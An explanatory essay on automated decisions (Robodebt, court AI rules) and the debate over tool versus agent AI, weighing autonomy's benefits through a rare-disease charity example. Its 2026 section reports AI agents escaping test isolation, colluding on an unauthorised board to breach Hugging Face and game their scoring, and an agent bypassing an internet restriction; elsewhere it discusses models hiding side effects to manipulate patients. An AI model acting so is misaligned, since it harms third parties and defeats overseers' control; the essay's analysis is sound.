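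This seems reasonable for traffic tickets, but the right to appeal protects only people who use it. If a machine decides a million claims and gets 1 per cent wrong, it makes 10,000 mistakes. If one in ten of the people affected appeals successfully, 9,000 mistakes stand. People who are ill, frightened or unable to read the decision letter may be the least likely to appeal.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used a scheme with this weakness, called Robodebt, to look for people who had received too much in welfare payments. A computer applied a simple rule that anyone could have worked out on paper. The scheme used neither advanced AI nor a language model.

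Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. Robodebt often divided the year's earnings by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. His annual income was 13 × A$1,500 = A$19,500, so the system calculated

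A$19,500 / 26 = A$750

for every fortnight, including those in which he had earned nothing. It then concluded that he had claimed too much. He had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and later agreed to repay what it had collected and cancel the rest. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". People could appeal, and a tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt, but the government neither challenged those rulings nor stopped averaging.

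A more intelligent system would have detected that people don't earn the same amount every fortnight. Government lawyers had also seen the problem and warned in 2014 that the method needed a change in the law, but officials went ahead anyway. With a more intelligent system, the same officials might have made fewer false claims, or they might have written more convincing letters demanding the money.

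### Rules for AI in courts

More than 60 per cent of American federal judges have tried AI at least once, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Systems for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are exempt. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, test for accuracy, keep technical records, and design them so that a person can oversee and overrule them. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The makers' duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

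The General Data Protection Regulation, a European law that has applied since 2018, generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Countries can pass laws allowing such decisions, provided the laws also protect the people affected.

American rules vary from court to court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change that requires people to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The federal appeals court that removed the Mississippi judge had earlier decided against requiring lawyers throughout its region to certify their use of AI, according to Vaquill AI. In England, the Civil Justice Council has proposed that witnesses in civil cases sign a declaration that no AI tool produced or influenced the content of their statements.

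## Whether the benefits need autonomy

In medicine, science and law, most AI systems so far have left the next step to a person. A radiologist decides whether to call a patient back for more tests, and a judge decides whether to believe a brief. If smarter systems of this kind could supply everything people want from a superintelligence, nobody would need to build a machine that acts by itself, and it would matter much less whether such a machine would be good.

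### A map that doesn't drive

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for tools while he was helping to run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent agent a utility function that was good for humans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) thought such an agent would be more than 90 per cent likely to lead to disaster, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design. He also thought the institute had overlooked tools, which he considered safer.

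Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by working out which action *A* would do best on some measure *P*, given data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool displays *A* along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ask for another or ignore them all.

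Google Maps gains nothing if the driver takes its advice, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky expected that even a machine with general intelligence could work this way, because programmers could leave out the instruction to act. Some people objected that a tool would need to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it already had and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. People could later let it collect some data without approval, one type at a time, after finding that approval wasn't needed.

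### Advice that nobody can check

Yudkowsky responded within months in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a machine clever enough to plan for us would pose many of the same problems as an agent, because it would need similar machinery. It would have to understand what its user wanted, predict the effects of actions, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain its choice.

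Finding good plans can be very hard even when checking them is easy. Anyone can check whether a series of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that improved on such work would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than scoring a list of routes.

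Explaining the plan may be harder still. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, when nobody can confirm that the protein will even fold as predicted. AlphaFold has weakened this example, because biologists can now compare one program's prediction with another's before they make the protein. But they would still have to test whether it cured anyone. A reader's joke in the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* makes a similar point. A program works out how to bring peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left.

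If designers reward the machine for its explanations, it may choose them for their effects. Yudkowsky repeats another reader's story about a man who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die of it soon. He believes this and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers a way round this problem. Designers can have a machine rank actions by what would happen if someone took them, without ranking its messages by how people will respond. Suppose treatment A cures 60 per cent of the patients who take it and treatment B cures 40 per cent. Everyone offered B would accept it, but A has unpleasant side effects and only half would accept it. For every 100 patients, a machine scored on recoveries would expect

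0.5 × 60 = 30

from recommending A honestly, and 40 from recommending B. If it hid A's side effects and so persuaded 90 per cent of patients to accept it, it would expect 0.9 × 60 = 54. It therefore has a reason to hide them. A machine scored only on what each treatment does for those who take it would rank A first and gain nothing from the deception.

This is a good answer to the worry about manipulation if developers train the machine that way. Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons. Training chatbots on people's ratings already encourages some flattery. His answer also doesn't help a patient who can't tell whether honest advice is correct.

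### Ability without a free hand

Drexler thinks a superintelligence could be a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, rather than a single mind. In his main example, a superb AI translator might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is finished when it has produced the text, so it has no reason to acquire money or resist being turned off. Developing new services would be another service, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

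Drexler accepts that people will want some agents, and that traders and armies will hand over decisions that have to be made in a fraction of a second. He thinks they have much less reason to hand over strategy, where speed matters less, mistakes are more serious, and people have time to evaluate advice.

Companies have since moved away from his picture in one respect, by building single models that translate, write programs and discuss symptoms. A general model can still provide a bounded service if it does one task at a time and keeps no goal afterwards. But its limits then depend on how people use it, whereas a system that can only translate is limited by its design.

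The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, treats systems with only one of these properties as the least worrying. For example, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Aguirre thinks systems with two need careful management, and he would ban systems strong in all three until they can be built safely. He would enforce the ban partly by capping the computing power that developers use.

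Aguirre would allow people to combine components into a general, capable system, as long as they could follow what it was doing and made the important decisions themselves. Any part that acted autonomously would need a guarantee, by which he means a number and a reason to believe it. For example, an engineer might claim that an off switch will fail less than once in a million uses, and support the claim with a mathematical proof about the software. Such proofs are possible today for short programs and simple properties, but not yet for the behaviour of a large language model.

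The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to remove the agent altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it or trying to please people. One part would propose theories to account for the data and estimate how probable each theory was. The other would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

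P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose the machine estimates a 70 per cent chance that a disease comes from a missing enzyme and a 30 per cent chance that it comes from an overactive immune system. A drug has a 60 per cent chance of working in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. The machine should report a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 that the drug will work, and it would have no preference about whether anybody then took it.

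Scientist AI could also check other people's agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. The paper is a research plan, not a report on a working system. Its main unproven assumption is that a machine trained only to explain and predict can keep up with machines that also learn by acting.

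In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposes systems that remain under human control and have superhuman ability only in particular domains, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. Limiting a system's subject matter does not by itself limit its autonomy, because a system confined to medicine could still prescribe drugs without asking anyone. Medicine is also a broad domain. Finding a new treatment may require knowledge of chemistry, statistics and the law on clinical trials, so a medical superintelligence could end up fairly general.

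The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton and Bengio signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its preamble says that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity. The signatories therefore expect to keep many of the benefits during a ban, but how many they would keep depends on what an agent can do that a tool can't.

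### One rare disease, three machines

Suppose 400 people in the world have an inherited disease that slowly weakens their muscles. No company is developing a drug, because there are too few patients to pay for one. A few parents have set up a charity and want to know whether any drug already on sale for another disease would help.

The parents could start with a narrow tool that predicts how strongly each of 3,000 approved drugs will attach to a given protein. It gives them 20 candidates in an afternoon, which saves a laboratory from testing the other 2,980. If a prediction is wrong, the charity wastes money on a test or misses a useful drug. But the parents have to enter the protein themselves, and they won't know which one to enter if nobody knows what causes the disease.

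A general adviser can help with that. It might find an old case report, in a language none of the parents can read, about a patient who grew stronger while taking a drug for high blood pressure. It could suggest why the drug helped, identify a protein that might be involved, and design an experiment to find out. This would help people with a rare disease a great deal, because often nobody has had time to read everything and think about it.

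The adviser also exposes the parents to new errors, since it might misread the case report or invent it. The parents are less able than a specialist to catch a mistake in the biology, and they badly want the answer to be yes. The same breadth also makes the adviser useful to people who want to do harm. Aguirre points out that someone who wants to make a chemical weapon today must find skilled chemists and persuade them to help. A capable and obedient AI could remove that obstacle unless its makers prevented it.

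An agent could go on to order the drugs, book time in an automated laboratory, read the results and choose the next experiment. It could write to doctors around the world to find patients. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons why people will prefer agents like this one.

His first reason is that people are slow. Someone who has to approve each step can hold up a project, as clinical trials hold up a new drug. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. Firms that trade in fractions of a second therefore can't have a person approve each trade.

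In the charity's project, the person matters less. Suppose each round of work takes one hour of computing, 72 hours in the laboratory and 24 hours for somebody to approve the next experiment. The parents could also approve ten rounds at a time. For 100 rounds, the totals are:

| Who approves the experiments | Hours | Days |
|---|---|---|
| A person, every round | 100 × 97 = 9,700 | 404 |
| A person, every tenth round | 100 × 73 + 10 × 24 = 7,540 | 314 |
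| Nobody | 100 × 73 = 7,300 | 304 |

The agent saves 100 days, but approving experiments in batches would save 90 of them. The parents would lose some control, because they would have to agree in advance to a range of experiments, such as any test on cells in a dish that costs less than £500. They would still keep the agent from spending all the charity's money or giving a drug to a patient.

If the work were all computing, having a person approve every step would lengthen each round from one hour to 25. But there would be less need for approval, because a bad simulation doesn't hurt anybody as long as the program running it can't affect anything else.

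Gwern's second reason is that a machine learns better if it can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog. The advantage can be large. Suppose the charity has to find the lowest effective dose out of 1,024 possible doses. Testing them in order could take more than a thousand tests. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

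Gwern is right that choosing matters, but a machine can choose a test without being free to run it. The adviser could name the next dose and a technician could test it, ten times in all. This is Karnofsky's answer about data again, and it works when there are few experiments and each takes days, but not when a machine has to learn from millions of attempts. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. People couldn't have approved all those moves, but they didn't need to, because the moves affected only a simulated board.

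Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to give advice. He adds that the agent would need enough data to learn when to hold back. The proof shows only that the agent is at least as capable. A hospital may prefer not to give a surgeon a key to its pharmacy, even though she could do everything with the key that she can do without it.

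Human checking takes time, and it also makes the result worse when a person overrules a better judge. Strong chess players with computers used to beat computers alone, but Gwern says that from about 2007 the players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes. Similarly, GPT-4 scored higher alone than doctors did when using it. But the parents don't have to judge the chemistry to be useful. Even if they don't know which molecule to try next, they can recognise that the agent shouldn't send their children's medical records to a supplier.

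The agent would save a large drug company about 100 days, and the trials that follow would probably take years. The parents might gain much more. If they have jobs, no employees and no scientific training, nobody may run the experiments without an agent. This seems the best argument for autonomy in research, but it would be considerably weaker if a charity could afford to hire one scientist.

### Work that consists of acting

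Some benefits can't come from a tool, because people want the work done for them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless taxis. A passenger can't specify every turn of the wheel, and the car has no time to consult anyone when a child runs into the road. A blind woman who wants to visit her sister gets little help from an excellent map because, as Gwern says, people want to arrive, not just to get good advice about the route.

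Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Karnofsky that most software already acts without human approval. A computer moves data around its memory without anyone approving each move, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture by itself. People notice the programs that offer suggestions because the others run out of sight.

The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think most of AI's economic value will come from practical work of this kind. Their 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the common view, shared by Amodei and Altman, that AI will benefit us mainly by speeding up research. Economies also grow by adding workers and equipment, and machines that could drive lorries, keep accounts and build houses would be like a vast number of extra workers. Erdil and Barnett add that research involves handling equipment and coordinating people, so an AI able to automate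 all of it could probably do most other jobs too.

If they are right, a world with only tools would be much poorer than it could be. But economic value is a poor measure of some benefits. A cure for the charity's 400 patients would hardly show up in the national accounts, however much it mattered to them. Much automation also needs autonomy but not a superior machine. Driverless taxis and warehouse robots, for example, don't need any knowledge of chemistry or contracts. Narrow agents like these have only one or two of the properties that worry Aguirre.

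Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) lists more familiar possible uses of general AI, including faster diagnosis, personalised teaching, and helping small organisations with problems that only large ones can now afford to tackle. A general adviser could do much of the diagnosis and teaching. Small organisations have a better reason to want an agent because, like the parents, they may lack people to act on advice.

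The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and claimed that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. The claim has some merit. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers have to let a rover steer round rocks by itself. It would get very little done if they had to approve every turn of its wheels. But the rover needs autonomy because it is far away, and it isn't especially intelligent.

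Language models are evidence against a strict link between capability and autonomy. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion from before today's agents, concludes that Karnofsky and his opponents were both "fairly wrong". AI had become much more general than the supporters of tools expected, yet it hardly acted on its own. This surprised the contributor, who had assumed that a machine would need agency to become so capable. Dennett himself argued in his 2019 essay *What Can We Do?* that we need intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues.

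### What autonomy cost in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

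A general adviser with the same knowledge could have explained to someone how to break into Hugging Face, but a person would have had to decide to do it. The agents also acted before anyone noticed. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

The incident is worrying mainly as evidence about how well isolation works. It doesn't show how often an agent would do such a thing in ordinary work, since few customers ask an office assistant to attack computers. Letting agents act freely inside an isolated computer seems a sensible compromise as long as they can't get out, and AlphaGo's games against itself never affected anyone. But a more capable agent will probably be better at finding a way out.

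The laboratories responded by giving up some of the speed they had gained from autonomy. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training intended for its next products, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

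The word "tool" is confusing here because, in the industry, "tool use" means that a model operates other software, such as a web browser, which lets it act as an agent. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped its best models from acting, though they may still have been able to answer questions. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests.

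Any estimate of what autonomy gains should include these pauses. The charity's agent finishes ten days sooner than if the parents approved experiments in batches. If its maker withdraws it for two weeks because similar agents have attacked somebody, the parents lose more time than they saved. People who wanted only an adviser may also have to wait, since the pauses in training delayed models that could have been used as either advisers or autonomous agents.

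Autonomy is new, and better safeguards could make such incidents rare, just as aeroplane crashes became less common. The days saved would then add up over thousands of projects. But aeroplanes became safer after investigators had studied the wreckage and engineers had changed the designs, which took time. It also helped that the damage from each crash was limited to the plane and whatever it hit.

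### Whether a tool stays a tool

Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain, but they can also do the reverse. As one reader wrote in a 2012 discussion of his objection, "Tools can be used to build agents." Someone with a general AI adviser can write a short program that requests the next action, carries it out, reports the result to the adviser and repeats.

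The short program won't turn every adviser into a good agent. A model that has learned only to answer questions may lose track of a long task or fail to recover from an error, so developers train models on long tasks and reward them for finishing. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its makers intend this. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of a test environment to repair a broken test. But the companies mostly do intend it, because customers will pay for agents.

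A developer who wanted an AI to remain a tool could withhold both this training and the connections to other software. Bengio proposes roughly this. Even so, a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which action would be most likely to make him rich, and have another program carry out each answer. The Scientist AI would have no aim of its own to hide, which removes one of the main dangers, but the user's aims might still be harmful.

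Control over how a model is used therefore depends largely on who holds it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to connect it to a bank account, watch for signs that a customer is using it as an agent, and cut that customer off. Once the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't do any of this. For this reason, Aguirre wants strict limits on releasing powerful models, though he admits that this conflicts with the aim of keeping power out of a few companies' hands.

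Competition makes restraint harder even for the people who have the model. Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe design, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. Gwern's main example is military drones. American officials promised that a person would always decide whether to kill, but he says that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

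The distinction between tools and agents also proved less reassuring than Karnofsky had hoped. He had guessed that it might explain why so few AI experts worried about controlling advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reports that he no longer believed the experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern. He had concluded that no established field was responsible for the subject.

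Still, this does not make agents inevitable everywhere. The pauses of 2026 showed that companies can stop running their most capable models as agents when they are frightened enough. Governments also keep people in charge of some decisions that machines could make faster, as European law does with court rulings. Such a rule is easier to enforce in a courtroom, where everyone can see who the judge is, than in a program running on a private computer.

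A tool can also turn into an agent without anyone changing the software. Suppose the parents' adviser prepares each order for the laboratory and waits for one of them to click "approve". At first they read every order carefully. After 200 orders without a mistake, they start clicking without reading. But if mistakes were independent and occurred in 1.5 per cent of orders, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 200. At that rate, parents who kept clicking without reading would approve about 15 faulty orders in the next 1,000.
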